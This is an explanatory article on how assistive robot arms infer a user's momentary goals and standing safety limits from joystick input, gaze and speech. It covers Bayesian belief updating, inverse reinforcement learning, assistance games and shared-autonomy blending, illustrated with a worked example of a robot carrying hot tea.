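# How assistive robots infer a person's standing safety objectives and momentary goals from conversation and behaviour

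## What an assistive robot has to find out about its user

Assistive robots help people with disabilities or limited mobility do everyday things such as eating, drinking and opening doors. *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that over 17 million people in the United States have a disability that limits independent living, and over 9 million have one that limits self-care. One established form of assistive robot is the wheelchair-mounted arm, a jointed arm with a gripper. It can save caregivers time and give its user back some independence.

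Steering a robotic arm with a joystick is slow because the arm may have seven degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), while the joystick has only two or three. The user therefore usually has to press a button to switch between modes, such as one in which the joystick shifts the gripper through space and another in which it turns the gripper. Wang and colleagues had participants use a seven-joint arm and a three-axis joystick to move a banana, pour cereal and open a cabinet. With conventional modes, an average trial took 111.9 seconds and included 11.1 mode switches and 52.7 interruptions in joystick input. A better layout of the axes reduced this to 76.8 seconds and 7.4 switches. All 11 participants were non-disabled and between 22 and 28 years old, so the people who need such an arm would probably do worse.

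People who cannot use a hand joystick have other devices, most of which convey even less information. A sip-and-puff switch responds to breath through a tube. In *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026), the operator of a four-legged robot with an arm uses a QuadStick, a mouth-operated controller with a single joystick. The paper reports that each change between the joystick's two axis assignments takes a few seconds. The tongue interface in *Clinical Evaluation of a Tongue-Controlled Wrist Abduction-Adduction Assistance* (2026) controls an exoskeleton, and people have used closely related interfaces for computers and powered wheelchairs. Gaze trackers, which estimate where a person is looking, add a signal that requires no effort from the user. In the Carnegie Mellon University doctoral thesis *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, Newman (2024) recorded gaze together with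 joystick movements while people used a robot arm in an assisted eating task.

If the robot can work out what its user is trying to do, it can supply part of the movement itself. This is the idea behind shared autonomy, in which the user's input and the robot's assistance together determine how the arm moves.

### Two kinds of objective, one problem

In a hypothetical case, a woman with limited arm movement uses a two-axis joystick to steer a seven-joint robot arm. A mug of hot tea, a glass of water and a pill box are on the table in front of her. She pushes the joystick left, towards the glass, so she probably wants the water. Whichever object she is reaching for, she also wants the arm never to carry hot liquid over her lap, because she could not push a spilling mug away in time.

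A user's momentary goal, or local objective, is what she wants from the task at hand. A standing safety objective, or global objective, is a requirement she has across tasks.

Both fit into one mathematical problem, which needs a few terms. A state describes the situation at one moment: the angles of the joints, the position of the mug, the heat of the tea, the place of her lap. An action is a step the robot can take, such as moving the gripper a centimetre. A policy is a complete way of behaving, a rule that gives an action for every state. A reward function scores states and actions by how well they serve an objective. A constraint is a limit that behaviour must respect whatever reward it would gain by breaking it. With momentary goal g and standing constraint c, the robot should

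choose the policy π that maximises E[R(π; g)], subject to E[C(π; c)] ≤ d.

R is the total reward the policy collects over the task, and C is the total penalty for breaching the constraint. E is the average over everything the robot cannot predict, such as a slipping grip, and d is the tolerance. Suppose C equals 1 for a delivery in which hot liquid passes over the lap and 0 for any other. Then d = 0.001 allows one such delivery in a thousand, on average. With imperfect sensors and motors, a tolerance of zero may rule out carrying tea at all. A problem of this form is called a constrained Markov decision process.

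If a penalty subtracted from the reward replaced the constraint, some task would always offer enough reward to outweigh the penalty. Suppose each second saved earns 1 point and each pass over her lap loses 10. When the direct route saves two seconds, the arm goes around her lap, but when it saves twenty, the arm carries the tea straight across. The constraint applies unchanged in both tasks, which is what makes it a standing objective.

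Some wishes are harder to classify. Suppose a user likes the arm to move gently in every task. If she would accept somewhat rougher movement to get a hot meal, this preference belongs in the reward function, as a term that appears under every goal. If jerky movement sets off muscle spasms, the same wish is a safety requirement, and the robot should treat it as a limit. Observation alone may not show which it is, because she steers gently in both cases.

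A user may have a rule that no hot mug can be near the edge of the table when her grandchild visits. This is still a standing objective, because it applies to every task during the visit. The robot's description of the state has to include whether a child is in the room, so that a mug near the edge counts as a breach only then. Without that information, the robot will see her object to the mug's position on some days and ignore it on others, and it will fail to infer the rule. In Newman's terms, the child is an "interactant", someone the robot must take into account but whose goals it does not serve. Friends at a restaurant table are also interactants when one diner eats with the help of a robot arm.

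Then the phone rings and she says "quickly". This momentary wish changes how much time counts in the reward for this delivery. It should not change the limit on hot liquid or carry over to the next delivery. Such wishes are common. According to the abstract of a thesis proposal at the CMU Robotics Institute, people change their goals in a household task depending on the context, who is coming to dinner and what they are currently able to do, and sometimes on a whim.

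### Four routes from evidence to objective

The robot can learn about either kind of objective from explicit or implicit evidence. Explicit evidence is what the user tells the robot, including her answers to questions. Implicit evidence is what she does for another purpose that the robot then interprets, such as joystick input, gaze, or a correction of the arm's path.

| | Explicit evidence | Implicit evidence |
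|---|---|---|
| Momentary goal | She says "the water, please". | She pushes the joystick towards the glass. |
| Standing safety objective | During set-up the robot asks about hot drinks, and she answers that they must never pass over her lap. | Each time she steers the mug herself, she takes it the long way round her lap. |

Joystick input counts as implicit evidence here because the user pushes the stick to move the arm and reveals her goal only as a by-product. Newman instead groups it with speech, because both take deliberate action. The user's purpose matters for inference because, when she only wants to move the arm, she will choose the most useful movement rather than the clearest signal, which she would choose if she meant to inform the robot.

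Joystick input arrives many times a second and takes her no extra effort, but it is ambiguous, because she may have taken the mug the long way round to avoid an armrest rather than to follow a rule. She can state a rule and its exceptions outright in a sentence, but only if she thinks to say it or the designer thinks to have the robot ask.

### Beliefs and the noisily rational user

None of this evidence settles the matter, so the robot keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the objectives the user may have. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, describe this as one of the main approaches to inferring intent. It is easy to interpret, they write, but depends heavily on the accuracy of its models and of its priors, the probabilities it starts from. Write θ for an objective, which may be a goal,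 a constraint or a pair of both, and e for a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

P(θ | e) = P(e | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(e | θ′) · P(θ′),

where the sum runs over all candidate objectives θ′. P(θ) is the belief before the evidence. P(e | θ) is the likelihood, the probability that a user with objective θ would produce this evidence.

The likelihood requires a model of the user. For behaviour, the standard choice is the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model, which assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

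P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)).

Q is the reward that a user with objective θ can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the actions she could have taken turns it into probabilities. β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she acts at random and her input carries no information, and as β grows her choices approach those of someone who never errs.

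In the table example, suppose the glass of water is on the left, the mug of tea straight ahead and the pill box on the right. She can push in those three directions, and a push has value 1 if it leads to the object she wants and 0 otherwise. With β = 2, she pushes left with probability 0.79 if she wants the water and 0.11 if she wants the tea or the pills. If the robot starts by considering all three goals equally likely, one push to the left raises the probability that she wants the water to 79 per cent, and a second raises it to 96. With β = 0.5, which might suit a user with a strong tremor, the same two pushes raise it only to 58 per cent. The robot will therefore act on too little evidence if β is set too high, and be slow to help if it is set too low.

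The prior matters just as much at first. Suppose she usually takes her medicine at this hour, so the robot starts with a probability of 80 per cent on the pill box and 10 per cent on each of the others. After one push to the left, the pill box is still slightly ahead, at 49 per cent to the water's 45. After the second push, the water is ahead at 86 per cent.

Two properties of the model cause problems in practice. First, the formula depends only on the product of β and Q, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, and choices alone cannot distinguish a user who chooses carefully from one who cares a great deal about the outcome. Second, evidence changes the robot's belief only when the candidate objectives predict different behaviour. The user is equally likely to push the empty gripper towards the glass whether or not she has a rule about hot liquid, so even a thousand such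 pushes would not change the robot's belief about the rule.

Designers also cannot rely much on other people's data to fill in what they don't know about a user. Newman trained a model to recognise what people were doing as they operated the arm, using their gaze and joystick signals, then tested it on participants whose data had not been used in training. Its performance varied widely between participants.

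### Assistance as value alignment

Newman's thesis treats this task as value alignment, the process of making a robot's objectives agree with a person's. He finds that definition too loose for assistance, because it leaves open whose preference prevails. Assistive value alignment also requires the robot to identify and carry out the human's preference. He calls such robots "autonomous in action but subordinate in goal". A white cane controls neither its actions nor its goals, while a conventional robot, as Newman describes it, controls both. An assistive robot controls only its actions, so it can choose how to bring the glass but not whether its user ought to want water. He formalises this as an assistance game, in which the human and the robot share the human's reward but only the human knows it at the start.

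Designers often collect preferences ex situ, which means away from the task. People might compare two trajectories in a driving scenario, for instance, and designers then use the pooled answers to train a model of what people prefer. Newman objects that such data are burdensome to collect, that a person's choice in an abstract situation may not match what they prefer when acting, and that the method misses preferences that change while the person works with the robot. He proposes using behaviour observed in situ, during the task, instead. Earlier researchers had shown, for example, that a robot carrying a coffee mug can learn from a person's push to go around a laptop instead of over it.

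The burden of stating preferences is a persuasive reason to infer momentary goals from behaviour, since nobody wants to fill in a questionnaire before each glass of water. It is a weaker reason to infer standing safety objectives. Describing an entire table setting is a real burden, but "never carry hot liquid over my lap" takes seven words. Learning safety rules from behaviour during the task is also risky, because the clearest correction comes when the robot is already holding the tea over the user's lap. A mug that strays over a laptop in an experiment does little harm, but the same mistake over a person's lap could scald them.

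### Limits that do not come from the user

Some safety limits should not depend on inference. Manufacturers and standards bodies set them before anyone uses the robot. The main international standard is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and person carriers, including applications that involve contact between robot and human. It does not apply to medical devices, so a robotic arm sold as one needs other rules. It has an acknowledged gap on collisions because no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed when it was published.

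ISO is revising the 2014 edition, which was still in force in early August 2026. The replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft in the approval phase in June 2026. The draft that ISO put to a vote in 2024 has clauses on extreme temperatures, collisions, autonomous decisions, speed and force control, and limits on where a robot may operate. The new edition also leaves out medical applications.

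The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, also sets requirements for robots that learn. NSAI (2025), the Irish standards body, reports that the risk assessment for a machine with self-evolving behaviour must take into account how the machine behaves after it goes on the market. Where machine learning performs a safety function, an outside body must validate it. A robot that learned its rule about hot liquid from its user could well fall under both provisions.

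Limits of this kind enter the formula above as further constraints alongside c, and the robot's belief about the user cannot loosen them. A general standard can't cover the particulars of one woman's lap, so her own rule has to be added to it. The arm should move the mug more slowly than the manufacturer's maximum if she wants it to, but if she calls "faster", it can speed up only to that maximum.

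## How inverse reinforcement learning turns behaviour into an objective

Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead uses a person's behaviour to infer the reward function they were probably pursuing. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) traces IRL to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell, though control theorists had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s.

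An IRL method needs a record of what the person did in each situation and a model of how actions change the world. It predicts how a person with each candidate reward function would behave, compares those predictions with what the person did, and gives more weight to the candidates whose predictions fit best.

### One detour, two explanations

Suppose the woman at the table steers the mug of hot tea to a stand on the far side of her wheelchair. The short path, over her lap, has length 3, and the detour has length 5. Each unit of length subtracts 1 point from a path's score. The robot assigns equal probability to two possible extra penalties for crossing her lap, 0 and 5 points. With β = 1, the noisily rational model converts each path's total score into the probability that she chooses it.

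| | Total, short path | Total, detour | Probability of short path | Probability of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −3 | −5 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Penalty of 5 | −8 | −5 | 0.047 | 0.953 |

The 0.119, for instance, is e⁻⁵ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵).

She takes the detour. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief in the penalty rises from 0.5 to

0.953 × 0.5 / (0.953 × 0.5 + 0.119 × 0.5) = 0.89.

Each detour multiplies the odds of the penalty by eight, so a second one raises the robot's belief in it to about 98.5 per cent. If she then carried the mug straight across, that belief would fall to 77 per cent. A robot that started with a belief of only 10 per cent would reach 47 per cent after one detour and 88 per cent after two.

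A robot would still accept a penalty of 5 if avoiding it required a long enough detour. Inverse constraint learning infers limits that the robot must keep to, however long the detour.

The detour has the same total, −5, under both candidates, so all the evidence comes from the short path she could have taken but didn't. If the robot left out the formula's denominator, which adds up the alternatives, its belief would stay at 0.5 however many detours she made.

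In his Virginia Tech master's thesis, *Inferring the Human's Objective for Human-Robot Interaction*, Hoegerman (2024) shows that a robot can learn the opposite of what a person wants if it ignores the other ways she could have acted. In his example, a robot learns whether to carry a cup upright or on its side. The person wants it on its side and demonstrates this. Her demonstration scores −5 under the correct objective and about −1.6 under the wrong one, so a robot that compares only these scores concludes that she wants the cup upright. The robot has to consider the alternatives to find that −5 is the best score available under the correct objective, while she could have scored 0 under the wrong one by holding the cup upright.

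A real arm can follow infinitely many paths, so the robot has to approximate the denominator. Hoegerman compares two common approximations. Averaging over a random sample of paths works better when people choose erratically, and using only the best path's score works better when they rarely err. He then adapts a sampling method from statistics and tests it in three tasks where 10 people physically corrected a robot arm's movements. The adapted method learned their objectives with significantly less error than the baselines.

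### One best reward: the maximum-entropy version

A penalty can take any value and a real reward function has many parts, so in practice there are many more than two candidates to consider. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes each path by a list of features, such as its length and the number of times it crosses the lap. The reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features, and the method has to find the weights.

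Many patterns of behaviour match the same average features, so Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. This is the pattern that shows no preference between paths beyond what the observed averages require. It gives each path ζ the probability

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where f(ζ) is the list of features, θ the list of weights and Z(θ) the sum of the numerator over all possible paths. This is the noisily rational model applied to whole paths, with β absorbed into the weights.

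To learn the weights, the method repeatedly compares the average features of the observed paths with those the current weights predict, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Suppose the woman's path crosses her lap in one delivery out of ten. The weight on length stays at 1. With no penalty for crossing, the formula predicts that 88 per cent of deliveries will cross her lap, so the method raises the penalty. At a penalty of 4.2 the prediction matches the observed 10 per cent, and the method stops and outputs 4.2.

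If she takes the detour all ten times, no finite penalty fits best, because raising the penalty always makes her behaviour slightly more probable. Designers can prevent this with a regulariser, which discourages large weights. The size of the penalty then depends partly on how strong they make the regulariser, which is a problem because the penalty is supposed to reflect how much the user minds hot tea over her lap.

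Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Given the start and end of a trip, it predicted a route that covered 79 per cent of the distance driven, against 72 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route. They assumed that drivers weigh road types and turns the same way wherever they are going, so they could learn one set of weights from trips to many destinations. With those weights fixed, they could also use Bayes' rule to infer an unknown destination from the first part of a trip.

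An assistive robot could divide the problem in the same way. The woman's dislike of hot liquid over her lap would go into the weights, which stay the same across tasks, and the glass or the pill box would replace the destination. But the taxi weights describe 25 drivers as a group, while a robot arm has to learn one person's weights from far fewer movements.

The original method only approximates situations in which actions have random outcomes. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles them by making each choice depend only on what the person has seen so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

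### A distribution over rewards: the Bayesian version

The detour example, which ended with a probability for each candidate, was a small case of Bayesian IRL. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that behaviour usually carries too little information to single out one reward function, so a method should return a probability distribution over all of them. In the form that Bajgar and colleagues use, the distribution after observing a set D of situations s and actions a is

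P(R | D) ∝ P(R) · Π [ exp(β · Q*(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β · Q*(s, a′; R)) ].

The product runs over the observed actions, and the sum runs over the actions a′ available in the same situation. Q* is the Q of the noisily rational model, computed for the candidate R. Designers can put what they already know into the prior, P(R). For example, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior under which most situations have a low reward and a few, such as reaching the goal, have a high one.

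This formula scores one action at a time, whereas the maximum-entropy version scores whole paths, so their predictions can differ. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Scoring whole paths gives each route a probability of one third. Scoring one action at a time gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two one quarter each, although the traveller has no reason to prefer the separate route.

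The Bayesian version takes a lot of computation because the robot has to solve a full planning problem to find Q* for each of very many candidate reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir reduce the work by moving through the candidates in small random steps. The best policy usually changes little from one step to the next, so the program can update the old policy instead of starting again.

Bajgar and colleagues avoid repeated planning by first inferring a distribution over Q*. They then calculate the reward in a single step, by subtracting the discounted value of the best next action from Q* for the current action. They report the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. They tested it in grid worlds, a lunar-landing game, a driving simulation and two Atari games, but not with a person steering a robot arm.

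### Whether to act or ask

If the robot must act without learning anything more, it needs only the average reward function, not the whole distribution. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is best for this average has the smallest expected loss. In the detour example, the average penalty is 2.5 before the robot has seen anything. The expected reward is then −5.5 for the short path and −5 for the detour, so the robot should already take the detour.

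The robot can also use the distribution to work out how much an answer would be worth. If it asks and learns that she doesn't mind, it can take the short path and save 2 points. Before any observation the chance of this is 50 per cent, so the answer is worth 1 point on average. The value falls to 0.22 after one detour and 0.03 after two. If interrupting her loses half a point, the robot should ask at the start but not after one detour. It couldn't decide this from a single best estimate, which would be "a penalty of 5" after either one detour or two.

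Choosing a path by its average cost can be dangerous. Suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure that carrying tea over her lap has no penalty, but leaves a 1 per cent chance that the penalty is 100, because a spill would scald her badly. The average penalty is then only 1, so the short path has an average cost of 4, against 5 for the detour, and the robot carries the tea over her lap. A risk-averse rule might instead compare the paths by their average cost in the worst 5 per cent of cases, which is 23 for the short path and 5 for the detour. Bajgar and colleagues' method allows such rules because it keeps the unlikely reward functions in the distribution.

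The robot can also use the distribution to choose what to find out next. The method in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks the starting situation from which a demonstration should be most informative. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot shows the person two movements and asks which she prefers, choosing the pair for which her answer should reduce its uncertainty most.

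### When the person knows the robot is learning

Standard IRL assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. A user who knows that the robot is learning may exaggerate her movements to make her objective clear, for example by swinging the mug much wider around her lap than she needs to.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the assistance game to cover such behaviour, and Newman uses this model. The game has a set of situations, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, and a rule for how their actions together change the situation. It also has a reward function with a parameter θ that only the human knows, a prior over θ and the starting situation, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Because the human and the robot share the reward, she has a reason to teach the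 robot about θ and it has a reason to learn, though the game doesn't directly reward teaching or learning.

The best pair of strategies is easier to find in an assistance game than in a general cooperative game, where each player must reason about everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees what both players can see and gives each of them a rule to follow. The human's rule might be "if you want the water, push left; if you want the pills, push right". The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is θ, so the number of possible states is the number of situations multiplied by the number of values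 of θ.

The robot can therefore act optimally from the current situation and its belief about θ, without remembering how it arrived at that belief. But the coordinator's solution assumes that the human and robot can agree beforehand on the rules each will follow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such rules.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that acting as standard IRL expects is not always the best way to teach a robot. In its example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot infers only that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of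 each instead, her items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

In a simulation with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, a program played the human and demonstrated movements on a grid to a robot that used maximum-entropy IRL. When the program chose its demonstrations to teach, the robot later acted with less regret than when the program collected as much reward as it could. This shows that some demonstrations teach the robot better than reward-maximising ones do, but it doesn't show that people would find them.

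### Reading actions as lessons

If the person may be teaching, the robot should interpret her actions accordingly. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, call a person pedagogic if she takes into account what the robot will learn from her action, and a robot pragmatic if it interprets her action on that assumption. They keep the noisily rational model but let the value of an action depend on the robot's belief b:

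P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)).

Here a_H is the human's action and a_R is the robot's, which she sees before she chooses. Q includes both the direct effect of her action and the better help she gets once the robot understands her. The robot uses the same formula as the likelihood when it updates its belief. This makes the definition circular, because the value of her action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on that value. The solution is an equilibrium in which the values and the interpretations are consistent with each other, and a computer can find it by working backwards from the end of the task.

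Fisac and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a human and a robot prepare a meal and only the human knows the recipe. In one scenario she wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. Only the salad contains spinach. She waits on her second turn. The pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad and knew the robot was watching would have added the spinach. A robot using standard IRL sees the same actions but doesn't infer that she wants soup.

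They then ran the simulation with four recipes and different amounts of noise in the human's choices. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right meal.

| Simulated human | Standard IRL | Pragmatic-pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never errs | 71% | 100% |

The gain is large when the human chooses fairly reliably and small when she doesn't, so a user whose tremor makes her input noisy may benefit less. The human in the right-hand column also teaches exactly as the robot expects, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a pragmatic robot is paired with someone who isn't teaching.

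### One round of best responses

Computing such an equilibrium for a whole task is usually too slow for a robot that has to respond at once. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified a class of assistance games in which a short calculation is enough. The calculation starts with a person who acts as if alone and a robot that interprets her by ordinary IRL. It then works out how a person would act if she anticipated that robot's response, and finally how a robot should interpret that person.

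Their example is a block-building task in which two blocks are already stacked and the human and the robot will each add one more. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other, an L, needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants both at the side, but the robot initially gives that goal only a 25 per cent probability. She puts her block at the side. Someone building the L alone would also do this half the time, so under ordinary IRL the probability rises to only 40 per cent, even if the robot assumes that she never errs. The robot therefore puts its block on top and completes the L. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have completed the L by putting its block at the side, so neither move gets her the shape she wants.

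A person who wants the L and anticipates the robot's response has a reason to put her block on top, because a block at the side might mislead the robot. If a person puts her block at the side, the pragmatic robot therefore becomes certain after that one move that she wants the other shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round reaches an optimal equilibrium under certain conditions. The sets of best teaching actions for different goals must not overlap. The person must be able to signal her goal and still do as well as if the robot had known it from the start. The proof also takes the limit in which both players choose without error.

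With realistic noise, the robot is no longer certain. Putting numbers into their formulas for the block example, with the same 25 per cent starting belief and the simulated robot's own β set to 1, gives a belief after her move of 86 per cent if her β is 5, 55 per cent if it is 2 and 33 per cent if it is 0.5. At 0.5, the robot builds the wrong shape.

The method also depends on the user deliberately teaching the robot. Suppose her goals occur as often as the robot expects, she never errs, and she pays no attention to what it infers. When she wants the L, she puts her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape. Overall, it succeeds in 62.5 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for ordinary IRL. If she does teach, it succeeds every time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots still give the user more control, because her actions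 have more influence on what the robots do. This helps someone with an unusual goal, provided she knows how to use that influence.

### What teaching asks of the user

To teach the robot, the woman at the table must know that it is learning and roughly what it currently believes. Fisac and colleagues assume that she can work this out from its behaviour, and treat her mistakes as noise. A robot can help her by displaying its belief. In Hoegerman's in-person study, people sharing control of a robot arm needed fewer inputs to guide it to their goal when it showed them what it had inferred. In an online survey, people were also more likely to hand over control to a robot that did this.

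She also needs a distinct action for each thing she might want to convey, and enough control to perform it reliably. A two-axis joystick allows few distinct actions, and a tremor can make them hard to tell apart.

The person and the robot must then agree on what her actions mean. Fisac and colleagues point out that pressing a blue button could mean "bring the red object" just as consistently as "bring the blue one", provided both sides use the same code. People tend to settle on the obvious code, though mathematically either works equally well. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how a human and an assistant could develop a code over many rounds while the human's wishes change. Their algorithms ensure that, over time, the pair earns on average at least about 63 per cent of the reward that the best fixed code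 would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. But their method requires the human to follow an algorithm too, and it assumes the assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas a robot arm can't directly see how satisfied its user is.

Finally, teaching has to be worth the effort. In the paperclip example it was, because a tiny sacrifice improved a large amount of the robot's later work. For someone who steers slowly and tires easily, one exaggerated detour may be worthwhile if the robot will carry her tea every day afterwards. A detour makes much less sense for showing which glass she wants now, when reaching for it would take no longer.

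## Inferring the momentary goal from controller input and gaze

When a user reaches for a glass, the robot has to infer what she wants from movements she would make anyway. In shared autonomy, the robot reads the joystick many times a second, each time updating its estimate of her goal, working out a movement that would help, and combining that movement with hers.

### One push of the joystick

The woman at the table pushes the stick in a direction between the glass and the mug. Seen from the gripper, the glass is 26 degrees to the left of her push, the mug 46 degrees to the right and the pill box 102 degrees to the right. A simple version of the noisily rational model scores the push by these angles alone:

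P(push | goal) ∝ exp(β · cos φ),

where φ is the angle between her push and the direction of the goal. The cosine is 1 if she pushes straight at an object and −1 if she pushes straight away from it. With β = 2 and equal starting beliefs, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| | Glass | Mug | Pill box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| exp(2 × cosine) | 6.05 | 4.06 | 0.67 |
| Belief after one push | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
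| Belief after a second, identical push | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

The 0.56 is 6.05 divided by the sum of the three numbers in its row. After the second push, the robot multiplies each belief by the corresponding number from that row and again divides by the total. The denominator that was essential in the detour example cancels here because the stick can point in any direction, so the denominator is the same for every goal.

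A designer has to decide what counts as one push. At 30 readings a second, holding the stick still for half a second produces 15 readings. If the robot treated each as fresh evidence, its belief that she wants the glass would pass 99 per cent, although she had made only one decision. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this cosine rule but averages the input over one second. It also caps the belief in any goal at 95 per cent to prevent overconfidence.

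The robot must then choose its own movement. If it headed for the most likely object after one push, it would have a 44 per cent chance of being wrong. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020) instead have it move towards all the goals at once, in proportion to its belief in each. If the three objects are equally far away, the robot moves 6 degrees to the right of her push after the first push and 5 degrees to the left after the second. The arm gets closer to both the glass and the mug without committing to either.

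Finally, the robot blends the two commands. Farhadi and colleagues give the common rule, a weighted sum:

final command = (1 − α) · user's command + α · robot's command.

At α = 0 the user has full control and at α = 1 the robot does. If the robot heads for the glass at the same speed as she pushes, the arm moves 13 degrees to the left of her push at α = 0.5 and only 2.5 degrees to the left at α = 0.1.

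Many systems raise α as the robot becomes more confident in its prediction. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023), a survey, describes a common measure of confidence that is zero beyond some distance from the predicted goal and rises as the robot gets closer. This measure works when objects are far apart. On a crowded table, the gripper may pass close to the mug on its way to the glass, and if the robot has predicted the mug, it will help most while the person is trying to move past it.

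Blending can also violate a standing safety objective that each command satisfies on its own. Suppose she steers the tea around the left side of her lap while the robot plans a route around the right. An even blend of the two would carry the tea over her lap. The robot therefore has to check the blended command against the objective, not just its own plan.

### Close objects and missing axes

In the table above, each push multiplies the odds that the person wants the glass rather than the mug by about 1.5, so the robot needs four pushes to reach 80 per cent confidence. If the objects stood closer together, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.85, each push would multiply the odds by only 1.1 and the robot would need 14.

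The delay is often harmless. Aronson and Admoni (2022) point out in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* that when two goals require the same movement, the user's input can't distinguish them, but the robot doesn't need to identify which one she wants. When the movements diverge, the robot does need to identify her goal, and her input starts to indicate which one it is.

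They prove a version of this for a noisily rational user with β = 1. Let R be the smallest loss that any wrong action would cause. With n possible actions, the probability that she chooses a wrong one is at most

(n − 1) · e^(−R) / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−R)).

With five actions, this limit is 35 per cent when R is 2 and 1 per cent when R is 6. So the worse a wrong move would be, the more likely she is to give the robot the input it needs. The expected regret of the robot's assistance falls towards zero as R grows, as long as the loss from the worst mistake doesn't grow exponentially with R.

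The proof assumes that she can make the best movement, which a joystick with modes often prevents. Suppose the pill box is on a shelf directly above the glass, and her joystick is in the mode that moves the gripper horizontally. She would push forward for either object. A robot that knew she wanted the pills would start to raise the gripper at once, but a robot that infers her goal from the joystick has to wait until she switches modes and pushes up. She has made no mistake, and the limit comes from what Aronson and Admoni call "the constraints that the system itself puts on the user's behavior".

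One remedy is to start the joystick in a mode where the goals require different inputs, an approach that Aronson and Admoni credit to Gopinath and Argall. Another is to switch modes for the user. LAMS, a 2025 system cited by Fu and colleagues, does this with a large language model.

### What gaze adds

People usually look at an object before they reach for it by hand, and they can look at the pill box whatever mode the joystick is in. A robot could therefore infer the goal from gaze while the joystick input is still ambiguous.

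Much of the research on this uses one set of recordings. In *HARMONIC*, Newman, Aronson and colleagues (2018) recorded 24 people as they used a two-axis joystick to position a robot arm's fork above one of three marshmallows. The joystick had three modes, and the robot speared the marshmallow when the participant pressed a button. Cameras in a pair of glasses tracked the participants' eyes. Each person did five trials at each of four levels of assistance, for a total of 480 trials and about five hours of control. α was 0 at the lowest level and 1 at the highest, where the joystick served only as evidence about the goal. The participants were new to the task, and 17 of them were between 18 and 24.

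The robot in HARMONIC inferred the goal with a form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It then chose the action with the best average value across the three marshmallows, as if the true goal would become certain one step later. This assumption makes the computation manageable, but it gives no value to waiting or moving just to learn more about the goal.

Newman later identified five patterns in how these participants combined gaze and joystick. In exploration, people move their eyes a lot and the joystick little. In pursuit, they follow the robot with their eyes. In correction, they glance between parts of the scene while the robot moves. In toggling, they make short, rapid joystick movements. The fifth pattern is mode switching. A person who glances at a marshmallow may therefore want it or may only be looking around.

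In *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni found that only 16 per cent of the fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one thing) in the HARMONIC dataset were on a possible goal. Ten per cent of trials had no such fixation. People mostly watched the robot, so simply picking the object nearest the user's gaze would often fail.

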